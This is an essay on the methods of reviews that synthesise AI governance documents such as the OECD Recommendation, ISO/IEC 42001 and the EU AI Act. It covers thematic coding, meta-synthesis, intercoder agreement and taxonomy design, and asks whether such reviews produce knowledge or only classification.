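# Whether thematic syntheses of AI governance documents produce knowledge or only taxonomies

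## What AI governance documents are and how reviews combine them

An AI governance document sets out how artificial intelligence should be built, used or overseen, and may be a set of principles, a guideline, a framework, a standard or a law. Companies, ministries, international bodies, professional societies and charities have issued many of them since about 2016. In response, researchers have collected these documents, sorted their contents into themes and published the result, often as a new framework. This kind of review is a document synthesis. People who write and use these reviews need to know whether the reviews add to knowledge about governing AI or only organize other people's statements.

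### Four kinds of document

Google's *AI Principles* are a company's statement about its own conduct. The current version has three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Under the second, Google promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", without defining "appropriate" or naming an outside body to check compliance. Google can also change the text at any time. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, first outlined the principles in 2018, and in February 2025 the company dropped its earlier pledges not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, according to Daily Sabah's *Google removes vows not to use AI for weapons, surveillance* (2025).

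Governments acting together produce a second kind of document. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which has 38 member countries, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, in May 2019. It contains five principles, including transparency and accountability, and five recommendations for national policy. Governments that adhere to it make a political commitment but take on no legal duty, and the OECD expects them to do their best to follow it. The OECD's Council revised the text in 2023 and 2024, partly to cover generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content.

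A management standard deals with how an organisation runs itself. ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and a sister body published in December 2023, lists requirements for an "AI management system": the policies, objectives and processes through which an organisation handles its AI work. The standard covers risks across the whole organisation, not the details of particular applications (ISO, 2023). *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026), which compares the standard with a voluntary American framework and European law, reports that accredited bodies can certify an organisation against it, typically for three years with annual surveillance audits. A hospital could therefore hold a valid certificate while one of its diagnostic tools performed badly.

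The European Union's AI Act is a binding law that entered into force in August 2024. It prohibits some uses of AI and places requirements on "high-risk" systems, including a conformity assessment, which demonstrates whether a system meets those requirements. The text in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that regulators elsewhere have mostly preferred ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations. Binding law can also change, as when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 because technical standards were late and compliance had proved more burdensome than expected. According to Dhiman, the main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems now start in December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products in August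 2028.

Lawyers use the term "soft law" for texts such as Google's principles and the OECD Recommendation, which have no legal force but can still influence decisions. A synthesis that mixes soft law with statutes combines promises and expectations with enforceable duties.

### Why the pile grew and why reviewers sorted it

In *Artificial Intelligence*, an early and influential review, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) gathered 84 documents, 88% of which appeared after 2016. The AI Ethics Lab in Boston counted 117 documents on AI principles from 2015 to 2020, with private companies issuing the most, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). Legislation came later. US states went from one AI-related law in 2016 to 49 by 2023 and 131 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance*, and *AI policy*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, puts the figure for 2025 at 150.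 The OECD's online database now covers more than 1,300 policy initiatives from over 80 jurisdictions and international organisations, according to *Introducing the OECD.AI Policy Navigator*.

These totals count different things, so they do not form a single growth curve. They also count publications rather than implementation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns readers to treat its data on national AI strategies as a sign of policy intent, not actual progress, because the data do not record whether or how well governments carried out the strategies.

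Reviewers began combining governance documents for several reasons. Jobin and colleagues wanted to know whether a global agreement on ethical AI was emerging. Ienca and Vayena (2020), in *AI Ethics Guidelines*, wrote for a Council of Europe committee and asked how 116 soft law documents could inform binding law. They also wrote the review because nobody could keep track of the documents any longer. Dhiman writes for companies that run separate programmes for certification, internal risk management and legal compliance, and so repeat much of the work in each. Reviews have since become numerous, and Ribeiro, Rocha and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Effective AI Governance*, synthesised nine of them. The largest mapping, MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), reports sorting more than 1,000 documents into several sets of categories.

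A review's findings depend on which documents it includes. Ienca and Vayena excluded legislation, official standards and anything from an intergovernmental body. Of the four examples above, only Google's principles would have met their criteria. Dhiman, by contrast, compared a law, a voluntary government framework and a certifiable standard.

### Kinds of review

Most of these reviews use the same few terms. A code is a short label that a reviewer attaches to a passage of text, and a theme is a group of codes that the reviewer judges to share one idea. A taxonomy is a set of categories with stated rules for sorting items into them. A framework is a taxonomy that reviewers offer as guidance on what to do. The names for the types of review come mostly from health and social research.

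| Kind of review | What reviewers do | Question they ask |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping review | Search widely and chart what exists on a topic, usually without grading the quality of each item | What is out there? |
| Principle-mapping | List principles and mark which documents mention each one | Who names what? |
| Thematic analysis | Code raw material, such as guidelines or interviews, and group the codes into themes | Which ideas recur? |
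| Thematic synthesis | Code the findings of earlier studies, group the codes into themes, and build broader themes from those | What do the studies add up to? |
| Meta-synthesis | Reinterpret the findings of several qualitative studies together | What explanation does no single study offer? |
| Framework synthesis | Sort material into categories chosen in advance, adjusting them where the material does not fit | How does the material fill out or strain this scheme? |
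| Realist synthesis | Use varied evidence to test and refine an account of how a measure works | What works, for whom and in what circumstances? |

Principle-mapping can be done with a grid, as in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), which lists guidelines along the top and issues down the side. Eight of the guidelines have a cross for public awareness and education about AI, and four have one for certification of AI products. A cross records that a guideline mentions an issue, but not how much the issuer wrote about it or how firmly.

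In practice reviewers combine methods from more than one row, so a review's label is a weak guide to how its writers reached their conclusions. Ienca and Vayena called their study a scoping review, and their search fits the name, since they screened four existing collections and the websites of 45 leading AI companies. But they then grouped passages into ethical categories that Jobin and colleagues had already drawn up, which is close to framework synthesis. Ribeiro and colleagues followed the steps of thematic synthesis, but under the time limits of a "rapid" review, with one person screening the literature and extracting the data.

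Unlike the other six, realist synthesis needs some record of what happened when people tried a measure, because the reviewer has to explain how the measure works. A reviewer can map principles or code guidelines without knowing whether anyone followed them.

### Four claims in one sentence

An audit is an examination of a system or an organisation against stated criteria. A review that says "Audits make AI companies accountable" could be making any of four claims, each of which needs a different kind of support.

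As a descriptive claim, it means that the issuers of governance documents present audits as a route to accountability. Anyone can check this by reading the documents, and the answer can be surprising. Jobin and colleagues found that data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main groups proposing audits to make AI more transparent, while the private sector mostly suggested technical solutions.

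As a conceptual claim, the sentence says that being open to audit is part of what "accountable" means. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a catalogue of metrics that defines accountability as a combination of responsibility, auditability and redressability (the possibility of putting things right for people whom a system has harmed). On that definition, a company that nobody can audit is not fully accountable, whatever its record. Observing more companies would not refute the definition. A critic would have to show that it combines things that should be kept separate, or leaves out something that matters.

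A count of documents alone cannot support the normative claim that companies ought to submit to audits. Going from "many issuers recommend this" to "this is right" requires a further premise about values or about whose judgement deserves weight.

The claim that audits reduce harm is causal: it means that audited companies do less damage than they would have done without audits. Researchers can't directly observe what would have happened without audits (the counterfactual), so they have to estimate it, for instance by comparing similar companies with and without audits. They also need to measure an outcome, such as a reduction in wrong decisions. A filed audit report shows that a company complied with a rule, which may or may not reduce harm.

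Reviews often start with one of these claims and finish with another. Ienca and Vayena do so openly. They describe a final phase that moves their findings from the descriptive to the normative level, in which they judge which interpretations of the principles are "the most effective" and so deserve adoption. Effectiveness is normally a causal matter, but their material was a collection of guidelines. Du's (2025) dissertation, *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI*, compares European, American and Chinese texts with those of the engineering association IEEE. Du wants to learn how enforcement affects governance outcomes and industry compliance, but the main method is to code documents and count mentions. Du finds, for example, that binding legislation makes up 37.9% of the regulatory approaches in the Chinese material. That figure describes what drafters wrote, not what companies did afterward.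 Dhiman is more guarded, and states that the article's taxonomy is conceptual and that no field studies or controlled experiments have yet validated it.

### The dispute

A sceptic would argue that most governance documents record what an issuer wants, or wants others to think it wants. Jobin and colleagues themselves noted the suspicion that companies use such texts to avoid regulation. Combining a hundred of these documents organises the stated preferences but doesn't turn them into anything else. Repetition adds little, because issuers borrow from one another. The G20 group of large economies drew its AI principles from the OECD Recommendation, so a reviewer who counts both texts may be counting one opinion twice. Sorting vague texts also doesn't make them more precise, and *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* found the principles too vague to guide practice.

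The sceptic can then argue that a document synthesis rearranges opinions. Jobin and colleagues derived categories from guidelines, Ienca and Vayena sorted more guidelines into those categories, and Ribeiro and colleagues sorted reviews. Du's dissertation ends by proposing a hybrid framework, which the next review can include as another document. None of these steps requires anyone to look at an AI system or at a person it affected. On this view, calling the result a framework gives it an authority that the method does not justify.

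The argument that thematic syntheses produce knowledge starts from the fact that people hold opinions, write them down and sometimes turn them into law. We can be wrong about who holds which opinion, and careful sorting corrects the error. Jobin and colleagues found no principle common to all 84 of their documents, and no African or South American issuers apart from international organisations. Neither finding could have come from a single guideline. Dhiman's comparison shows that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not establish that a product is lawful under the AI Act, because the standard concerns an organisation's management, while the Act concerns particular systems and the roles of those who supply or use them. This corrects a more practical mistake by consultants and compliance teams, who use tables matching clauses of the standard to articles of the Act as if meeting one meant meeting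 the other.

A defender can also argue that researchers must classify rules before they can test their effects. To test whether mandatory audits reduce harm, for example, they must first decide what counts as an audit, find the jurisdictions that require one, and separate those rules from others that use the same word for something else. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, exists partly to support such work. According to *Introducing AGORA*, its editors label each text by the risks, harms, governance strategies, incentives and fields of application it covers, so that others can analyse the whole body of rules reliably. Its entry for the AI Act has tags for 32 governance strategies, which a second editor has not yet checked. The defender needs to show only that a study of safety would be hard to start without something like these tags, even if the tags themselves make no one safer.

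A sceptic can accept all this and still ask who will run the study. Ribeiro and colleagues read nine reviews and still had to call for empirical validation of the practices those reviews recommend. The sceptic can take this as a sign that sorting has become an end in itself, while a defender can answer that Ribeiro and colleagues found the lack of validation by sorting.

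## How reviewers turn documents into themes

A document synthesis usually lists a few themes and the number of documents in which each appears. Reviewers create the themes by deciding which words to label, what to call them and which labels to group together. Most of their methods come from health research, where scholars wanted to combine interview studies.

### Coding line by line

*Methods for the thematic synthesis of qualitative research in systematic reviews* (Thomas and Harden, 2008) sets out the steps of thematic synthesis using a review that England's Department of Health commissioned on how to encourage children aged four to ten to eat healthily. The reviewers found eight studies of children's views and copied everything labelled as results or findings in the study reports into a database.

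Three reviewers then independently coded each line for its meaning and content, writing codes as they read without a starting list. The code "bad food = nice, good food = awful" covered both some boys' complaint that everything bad for you is nice and a report that some children threw away the food they knew was good for them and ate the crisps. Most sentences received several codes. After coding, the reviewers reread all the passages under each code to check that they had interpreted it consistently. They ended with 36 codes.

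They then grouped similar codes under broader ones until they had a tree with 12 descriptive themes, such as children's food preferences and the gap between what children know and what they do. One reviewer drafted a summary under these headings and two others commented on it. Descriptive themes stay close to the studies, so someone who had read all eight would recognise them.

Analytical themes go beyond the findings of the studies. Few of the studies had asked what would help children to eat better, so the reviewers put that question aside while they coded. They then considered, first alone and then as a group, what the children's remarks implied about it. Children cared about taste, treated health as secondary or even as a reason to refuse food, and wanted to spend their pocket money on sweets. The reviewers combined these points in the theme "Children do not see it as their role to be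 interested in health", and inferred that selling fruit and vegetables as tasty might work better than selling them as healthy. They produced six analytical themes and ten recommendations, and the recommendations were their own, not the studies'. Thomas and Harden call this stage potentially the most controversial because it depends on the reviewers' judgement and insight.

Later reviewers have adapted the procedure, sometimes to save time. For *Dying well with reduced agency*, a review of decision-making in dementia, brain injury and frailty, the lead reviewer had 49 papers and derived the first codes differently. For *A thematic synthesis of qualitative studies and surveys*, on painful endometriosis, one researcher wrote 189 codes and a second applied them to a fifth of the studies. The difference between 36 codes and 189 partly reflects how finely the reviewers chose to divide the text.

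### Themes that make a claim

The final stage can also produce only a heading. *Health Care Professionals' Experiences of Patient-Professional Communication Over Patient Portals* includes a table that runs from quotation to theme. One health worker's remark about having no time to answer messages becomes the code "No time to respond", which falls under the descriptive theme "Not enough time resources" and then the analytical theme "Health care professionals' work". That last label names a subject but makes no claim that anyone could dispute, whereas a parent might well dispute the claim that children see no role for themselves in matters of health.

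The psychologists Braun and Clarke (2024), in *A critical review of the reporting of reflexive thematic analysis*, call such headings "topic summaries". According to *Exploring Participants’ Experiences of Digital Health Interventions With Qualitative Methods*, they count a heading as a topic summary if a researcher could have written it before starting the analysis. By this test, "transparency" and "accountability" are topic summaries in almost any review of AI principles, since anyone who had glanced at the field could have predicted them. They can still help readers find passages, but they don't interpret them.

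Braun and Clarke divide thematic analysis into three groups. In coding-reliability work, several people apply a fixed codebook and measure how often they agree. Codebook approaches also use a structured list of codes but put less weight on accuracy. In reflexive thematic analysis, Braun and Clarke's own approach, researchers develop codes and themes as they read and treat their own viewpoint as a resource. Their 2006 article on thematic analysis had more than 190,000 Google Scholar citations by March 2024, but many of the people who cite it use a different approach. In 31 articles from one health journal, Braun and Clarke found researchers who claimed to follow their approach and then described a different one. They suspected that some had never read the 2006 article. A citation to Braun and Clarke is therefore weak evidence of how a reviewer reached a theme.

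### Meta-synthesis and "best fit"

Sandelowski and Barroso's *Handbook for synthesizing qualitative research* (2007) describes a longer sequence, in which reviewers search for reports, appraise them, classify their findings and then combine those findings. Reviewers can combine findings in a metasummary, which adds them together, or a metasynthesis, which interprets them. Sandelowski, quoted by Thomas and Harden, says that metasyntheses should be "more than the sum of parts" and offer interpretations that no single report contains.

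Reviewers can also begin with ready-made categories. In "best fit" framework synthesis, which health researchers at the University of Sheffield developed, reviewers find an existing framework close to their question, turn its headings into codes, and apply them to the material. They use ordinary thematic analysis on whatever doesn't fit and add any new themes to the framework. The method is quick, and it shows where the old framework fell short. But placing a passage under an existing heading takes less effort than arguing for a new one, so reviewers may keep the starting framework even where it fits poorly.

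*Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2024) did something similar with 200 AI documents from 37 countries. Ten researchers each read a share of the documents and looked for 17 principles that the team had taken from earlier reviews. The team then merged accessibility, diversity and inclusion into one category, combined auditability with transparency, and no longer listed solidarity. It also added principles that came up more than ten times and would not fit an existing category without changing its definition. The final list again has 17 principles, of which children's rights, education, labour rights and truthfulness are new. Corrêa and colleagues acknowledge that they defined the categories subjectively, guided by their reading of the documents.

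### Two invented clauses on audits

Two short clauses are enough to show how many decisions the procedure involves. Both are invented for this purpose.

- **Clause A**, as if from a ministry's guideline: "Providers should commission an independent audit before release and publish a summary of the results."
- **Clause B**, as if from a company's principles: "We audit our models regularly so that customers can trust them."

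| Choice | One reviewer | Another reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Which texts to include | Puts both clauses in one pool | Excludes company statements |
| 2. How much text to code at a time | Treats each clause as one unit | Splits Clause A into an audit and a publication |
| 3. How to word the code | Writes "audit" beside both | Writes "outside audit" beside A and "self-check" beside B |
| 4. Whether to record the force of the words | Ignores it | Marks A as a recommendation and B as a company's account of its own practice |
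| 5. Where to put the code | Groups "audit" with "liability" under "accountability" | Groups A with "disclosure" under "transparency", and B under "trust" |
| 6. What to conclude | "Audits make AI companies accountable" | "Issuers use 'audit' both for outside inspection and for internal checks" |

The first reviewer can report a theme supported by two documents, which looks like agreement between a government and a company. The second reviewer has found two practices that share a word. Neither has misread anything. Choice 3 matters most, because coding both clauses as "audit" omits the word "independent", and nobody working from the codes alone can recover it. Thomas and Harden recommend software partly because it lets reviewers trace a theme back to the original text.

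At choice 6, a reviewer moves from description to analysis. Anyone can check the second reviewer's conclusion against the two clauses it describes, but the first reviewer's conclusion is about what audits do, and neither clause contains evidence on that.

### When the sources only recommend

The children's studies contained evidence about children because researchers had asked them. A guideline mostly contains decisions about what ought to happen. According to Thomas and Harden, Sandelowski and Barroso separate a study's findings from its raw data and from the conclusions and implications that researchers add. *Bringing Method to the Madness* (2009), a review of Sandelowski and Barroso's handbook, likewise describes its subject as the results of primary qualitative studies. Recommendations belong with the conclusions, so on a strict reading a set of AI guidelines gives a meta-synthesis no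 findings to work on. A reviewer can get around this by treating the issuers as the people under study and each recommendation as evidence of what its issuer favours. But the resulting themes are about issuers, and a reviewer who presents them as a model of good governance is making a different claim.

Quality assessment also changes. Thomas and Harden rated each study on 12 criteria, including whether the researchers described their sample and used methods that helped children express their views. They kept all the studies, then checked the weaker ones and found that they had contributed comparatively little to the final themes. A guideline has no sample to describe, and although reviewers could ask whom the drafters consulted and what evidence they used, that would test the drafting process, and many published principles give too little detail for such a test.

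Principle maps also use the number of sources differently. Thomas and Harden cite the argument that a synthesis of concepts won't change if ten studies contain the same idea instead of five, because what matters is the range of ideas. In a principle map, the number of documents that contain a principle is often the main result.

The greatest loss is a way to check the analytical themes. The healthy-eating review also covered controlled trials, so the reviewers could compare programmes that followed their recommendations with those that did not. Programmes in line with the children's views tended to be more effective. Thomas and Harden say they could not have formed the hypotheses they tested without the thematic synthesis. This is a strong argument for synthesis as a source of knowledge, but it relied on having trials to compare. A reviewer who has only guidelines can form hypotheses about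 audits but has nothing to test them on.

### The complaint about thin results

Health researchers were complaining about superficial syntheses before AI governance reviews became common. In *Metasynthetic Madness*, Thorne (2017), a journal editor, describes receiving a stream of "quick and dirty" reports labelled metasynthesis. In her account, the researchers describe searching thousands of records, read a handful of papers in full and list what those papers have in common. Google Scholar results for "qualitative metasynthesis" rose from 10 new publications in 1995 to 3,250 in 2015. Thorne compares these syntheses to the tale of the blind men and the elephant, with each man's report standing for a study. Reviewers who keep only the features common to all the reports lose the trunk, ears and tail, and leave readers more certain than before that an elephant is a patch of thick, hairy skin.

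She also objects to treating a frequent idea as an important one. Researchers build on earlier work, and their supervisors and editors expect them to, so an idea may recur because it was influential early on. Drafters of AI principles also build on earlier work when they borrow from the OECD.

Thorne sees a use for tables. When she and colleagues tabulated studies of living with diabetes, they saw that researchers had worked almost entirely with well-educated white women who lived with a partner or carer. The table was valuable because it raised a question about the whole body of research. One of the tests she proposes for a metasynthesis is whether we learn something from it about the collection that we could not have known without systematic comparison. Jobin and colleagues' finding that no principle appeared in all 84 of their documents passes that test. A list of policy areas that doesn't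 explain where the sources conflict would probably fail it. Thorne suggests another name, such as "meta-tabulation", for reports that only collect common features.

In a nursing journal in 2019, Elisabeth Bergdahl made a similar complaint about meta-aggregation, a method whose main sponsor is JBI (formerly the Joanna Briggs Institute), which trains reviewers of health evidence. Reviewers using the method group findings of similar meaning into categories and write a synthesised finding for each category. De Vaal and Tamás (2021) quote both sides of the dispute in *The standard of integrity may be useful when assessing arguments*. Bergdahl compared the method to finding the highest common denominator: the more cases reviewers add, the fewer factors the cases share. In her view, a review of older people recovering from stroke had moved "from specific and actionable knowledge to broad generalization".

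Lockwood and colleagues replied for JBI, arguing that different users need different kinds of review and that health workers are mainly interested in delivering care, not in building theory. They said that grouping by meaning involves more than matching like with like, and doubted that an interpretive review of the stroke studies should have reached different results. Bergdahl replied in *Is meta-aggregation a viable method for qualitative evidence synthesis?* (2019).

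De Vaal and Tamás then judged JBI's reply by JBI's own checklist for assessing whether the parts of a study fit together. They found that JBI had attributed claims to Bergdahl that she had not made and had left many of its own claims unsupported. For instance, she had written that another kind of review *could* have produced different results, and JBI answered as if she had written *would*. They could not apply the same test to Bergdahl, because she had published no equivalent checklist. The flaws they found in the reply don't prove that JBI's method is unsound. JBI still maintains in its manual that its approach goes beyond "merely cataloguing original author findings".

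Neither side had AI guidelines in mind, and both arguments are weaker when applied to them. Bergdahl fears the loss of rich description, but most clauses on audits are short and have little description to lose, apart from qualifiers such as "independent". JBI defends aggregated findings as useful in practice. That is plausible when the findings come from patients, but harder to accept when they are advice from drafters who may never have tried it. "Aggregation" is a fair name for most principle maps and doesn't overstate what the reviewers did.

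### Would another team find the same themes?

Two recent reviews of AI governance in education come close to a natural comparison. Pourkarimi and Azizi (2026), in *AI Governance in Higher Education*, selected 24 scientific documents from 2020 to June 2025. *Designing an Integrated Model of Artificial Intelligence Governance in the Educational System* (2026) covers 42 documents from 2020 to 2025. Both teams used Sandelowski and Barroso's meta-synthesis and sorted the contents by thematic analysis.

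Pourkarimi and Azizi arrived at five groups of policy requirements (educational and research, ethical, technological, functional, and communicative), which they divided into 13 kinds of policy. The other team arrived at seven policy domains with 23 components, seven policy gaps, and a set of drivers at individual, organisational and wider levels. Transparency, justice and accountability appear in both models, but Pourkarimi and Azizi put them in the ethical group, while the other team made them the centre of its model.

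These differences don't prove that the method is unreliable, because one review covers universities and the other the whole education system, and the larger collection includes international policy reports as well as research. The second team cites the first, so the similarities are weak evidence that the method is reliable. Pourkarimi had also published a meta-synthesis in 2025, with another co-author, that has "four areas" of AI governance in education in its title. An education official who wants to know how many areas a policy should cover could find four, five or seven. Measuring how much of that variation comes from the reviewers would require two teams to code the same documents independently.

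Reviews of general AI principles vary more. Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls (2019) compared six prominent documents and reduced their 47 principles to five. Four come from medical ethics (beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice), and the fifth is explicability, which combines intelligibility and accountability. Fjeld and colleagues sorted 36 documents into eight themes. Jobin and colleagues derived eleven principles from 84 documents, and Corrêa and colleagues derived 17 from 200. Each scheme would also put a clause about audits under a different heading.

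| Review | Documents | Principles or themes | Likely place for a clause on audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floridi and Cowls | 6 | 5 | Explicability |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | 8 | Accountability |
| Corrêa and colleagues | 200 | 17 | Transparency, explainability and auditability |

Some of the lists' differences are only in how finely they divide the same topics. Privacy has its own heading in the two longer lists, while Floridi and Cowls treat it as part of avoiding harm, and a reader can translate between those schemes without much loss. Other differences are harder to translate. According to Corrêa and colleagues, Fjeld's team found professional responsibility in 78% of its documents, but the list of 17 has no heading for it. That list has headings for labour rights and children's rights, which are missing from Fjeld's eight.

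The number of principles also rises with the number of documents, partly because of the rule for admitting a new one. Corrêa and colleagues required more than ten mentions, which in a collection of 200 means just over 5% of the documents. In a collection of 36, a concern with the same share would appear in only about two documents, and a reviewer could easily leave it out. The total in each list therefore depends partly on a threshold, so it would be misleading to report Corrêa and colleagues' result as "there are 17 principles of AI ethics".

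### Scoring agreement

When two people code the same passages with the same codebook, they can measure reliability, meaning the degree to which different people who apply the same procedure get the same result. The simplest measure is the share of passages on which they agree, but some of that agreement would happen by luck. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960, known as Cohen's kappa:

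κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 clauses and decide whether to give each one the code "audit". Both apply the code to 35 clauses, both withhold it from another 35, and each applies it alone to 15, so they agree on 70%. Each has applied the code to half of the clauses. If they had done so at random, they would both have applied it to about 25 clauses and both withheld it from about 25, which gives 50% agreement by chance. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.40, which means the reviewers got 40% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. A widely used scale puts this score at the top of the range for "fair".

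The same 70% agreement can give a much lower kappa when a theme is common. If each reviewer applies "audit" to 80 of the 100 clauses, they would agree by chance on 68% (0.8 × 0.8 plus 0.2 × 0.2), and kappa falls to about 0.06. This matters for AI principles because words such as "transparency" appear in most documents, so two coders can agree often without showing much skill.

Kappa also measures agreement on only one step, the matching of passages to codes. It doesn't cover how the reviewers worded the codes, grouped them or drew conclusions. Two coders could label the invented Clauses A and B "audit" every time and score a perfect 1.0, even though the category mixed outside inspection with self-checking. Their coding would be reliable, but the category would not be valid, because it would not capture what its name suggests.

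Some reviewers use other safeguards. After the ten researchers had read their shares, Corrêa and colleagues had one member go through all 200 documents, and they settled doubtful cases as a team. Using a single reader makes the database consistent, but it doesn't show that a different reader would have produced the same one. De Vaal and Tamás discussed every uncertain case instead of calculating a score, arguing that their task was exploratory and their material small.

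Braun and Clarke raise a more basic objection in *Supporting best practice in reflexive thematic analysis reporting in Palliative Medicine* (2024). An agreement score assumes that a passage has a correct code, which careful coders will find. In reflexive analysis, the code comes from a particular person's engagement with the text and can change as that person reads further. A second coder would offer another interpretation, which could neither confirm nor refute the first. Glessmer (2026) quotes them as saying that such approaches "reject the notion that coding can ever be accurate". Braun and Clarke instead ask researchers to state their assumptions, describe their own position and explain how they reached their themes.

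That argument applies to interpretations, such as the claim that companies write about audits mainly to reassure customers, which readers can judge by the reasons given. But it doesn't apply to a finding that 40% of documents call for audits. Once the reviewer has defined "audit", that figure is right or wrong, and readers need to know whether someone else would get roughly the same one. Many AI governance reviews report counts like this, so their authors can't fairly cite reflexivity as a reason not to provide an agreement score.

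### Machines as coders

Software may make coding faster and easier to repeat, which would help with collections as large as the AI Risk Repository's set of more than 1,000 documents. In topic modelling, an established technique, a program such as BERTopic turns sentences into numbers that reflect their meaning, groups similar sentences and lists the words typical of each group. Someone must then name the groups.

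*What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) combined topic modelling with hand coding. The team collected 13 documents that the European Union, the OECD, the G20, the United Nations, UNESCO and the Council of Europe issued between 2018 and 2025, eight of them from EU bodies. One legal researcher coded six documents by hand and found 75 concepts, of which 18 appeared in all six. The team then ran BERTopic on each of the 13 documents, and two members, experts in law and computer science, named the resulting topics. This produced 100 topic labels for the EU documents and 58 for the others, with 26 in common. The team merged the codes and topics into 157 concepts and sorted them into ten themes.

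Those totals allow a rough check on how far the hand coding agreed with the machine's topics. Counting the 26 shared topic labels only once gives 132, and adding the 75 hand codes makes 207. If the team reached 157 only by removing duplicates, about 50 of the hand codes also appeared among the machine's topics. That overlap looks encouraging, but the topics were named by members of the team that wanted to combine them with the codes, who may have chosen familiar words. Only one person did the hand coding, so nobody can calculate how far a second lawyer would have agreed.

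The team published its documents and its program, so others can rerun the model, unlike a lawyer's reading. The result still depends on settings such as the minimum group size. People also decided how to merge the concepts and which level of government or business should deal with each theme, and this part of the work contains slips. In describing their method, Golpayegani and colleagues list a United Nations document among the six that the researcher coded by hand, but their summary of the codes lists the Council of Europe's convention instead. They also place sectoral oversight, which covers certification and incident reporting, at the level of single organisations in one passage and at the sectoral level in their overview.

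Even so, their scheme sorts some things better than the principle maps do. It separates mechanisms inside an organisation, such as testing and risk management, from oversight by sectoral bodies. A reviewer using it would have a reason to put Clause B in one theme and Clause A in another.

Unlike topic models, language models can read a clause, propose a code and give a reason for it. Qualitative researchers disagree sharply about whether they should. *We reject the use of generative artificial intelligence for reflexive qualitative research* (Jowsey, Braun and colleagues, 2025), a letter on behalf of 419 researchers from 32 countries, holds that reflexive analysis requires a human researcher who has a position and can reflect on it. *Beyond Binary Positions* (Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues, 2026) replies that outright rejection could cut qualitative research off from wider developments,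 and argues for critical use. *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI* (Greenhalgh) shares several of the letter's concerns, including bias and environmental harm, but would distinguish AI-led analysis from human-led practices. *Should Generative AI be Used in Reflexive Qualitative Research?* (Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer) points out that many models are open and adjustable, and argues that their attention to context suits qualitative work.

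These arguments are about what interpretation is, and they include no measurements of how well a model codes. That is the main question for a review that counts clauses, and reviewers can answer it by having people code a sample and calculating kappa between the people and the model. Comparing repeated runs of one model is a poor substitute, because it is like asking the same coder twice. One project that built a taxonomy of AI risk mitigations found language models unreliable at extracting items from documents, though newer models may do better.

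Even with a more accurate model, the reviewer would still make the six choices in the audit example, several of them while writing the instructions. If the reviewer asks for every clause that mentions an audit, the model should return Clauses A and B together. If the reviewer also asks who carries out the audit, the model can separate them.

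## When a classification counts as knowledge

Reviewers can put the two invented clauses on audits under one heading or two without misreading either. But some classifications are better than others. The periodic table lets a chemist predict roughly how an element will react, even one that nobody has yet examined. Library shelf marks also put things in order, but a librarian can't use them to judge whether a book is accurate.

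### Lists, taxonomies, typologies and theories

A list names items without a rule for what belongs on it. A taxonomy has rules. Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013), in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, give a strict definition for researchers who study computing in organisations. Their taxonomy T is a set of dimensions, each of which is a set of two or more characteristics:

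T = {D₁, D₂, …, Dₙ}, where each Dᵢ = {Cᵢ₁, Cᵢ₂, …}

Every object in a taxonomy must have exactly one characteristic in each dimension, so the characteristics can't overlap and must cover every case. A taxonomy of audits might have one dimension for who carries out the audit (the company or an outside body) and another for when (before or after release). Clause A fits because it describes an outside audit before release. Clause B describes an audit by the company, but the word "regularly" doesn't show whether it happens before or after release. The reviewer has to add a characteristic such as "unclear" or leave the clause out. Many real classifications put such cases in a category called "Other".

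Some scholars reserve "typology" for types that a researcher derives from an idea before looking at cases, and "taxonomy" for groups that come from the cases. A theory also includes claims about why things happen or what will happen next.

| Form | What it contains | Example about audits |
|---|---|---|
| List | Names, with no rule for membership | Safety audit, bias audit, privacy audit |
| Taxonomy | Categories with rules for sorting cases | Audits sorted by who carries them out and when |
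| Typology | Types derived from an idea | Audits that deter misconduct and audits that detect it |
| Theory | Claims about causes or future cases | Outside auditors find more faults because they don't depend on the team they examine |

Writers often ignore these distinctions. Nickerson and colleagues surveyed 73 papers that proposed new classifications, mostly in information systems, computer science and business. They found no link between the term a paper used for its classification and the method used to develop it. Some papers presented plain lists as taxonomies, and 30 didn't identify any method. Varshney, Nickerson and Muntermann (2015), in *Towards the Development of a Taxonomic Theory*, argue that some taxonomies can become theories if they meet further conditions. But they use "theory" in a broad sense that includes theories for analysing a subject, which need not explain or predict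 anything.

### Rules, coverage and use

Nickerson and colleagues wanted to replace guesswork in building taxonomies with a procedure. The researcher first decides what the taxonomy is for, because the purpose determines which features matter. A buyer who cares about processing power needs a different taxonomy of computers from a buyer who cares about how people use them. The researcher then alternates between sorting real cases and proposing dimensions from general knowledge, and stops when certain conditions are met, for instance that the latest round added no new dimension and that every characteristic applies to at least one case.

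A finished taxonomy should have few enough dimensions for people to grasp but enough to tell the objects apart. It should also cover all known objects, leave room for new ones, and help explain the objects without describing every detail. The first two requirements conflict, and Nickerson and colleagues leave the balance to judgement. They aim for a useful taxonomy and say that no one can define the "best" or "correct" one. The only sufficient sign of usefulness they offer is that other people use the taxonomy, which they admit is circular.

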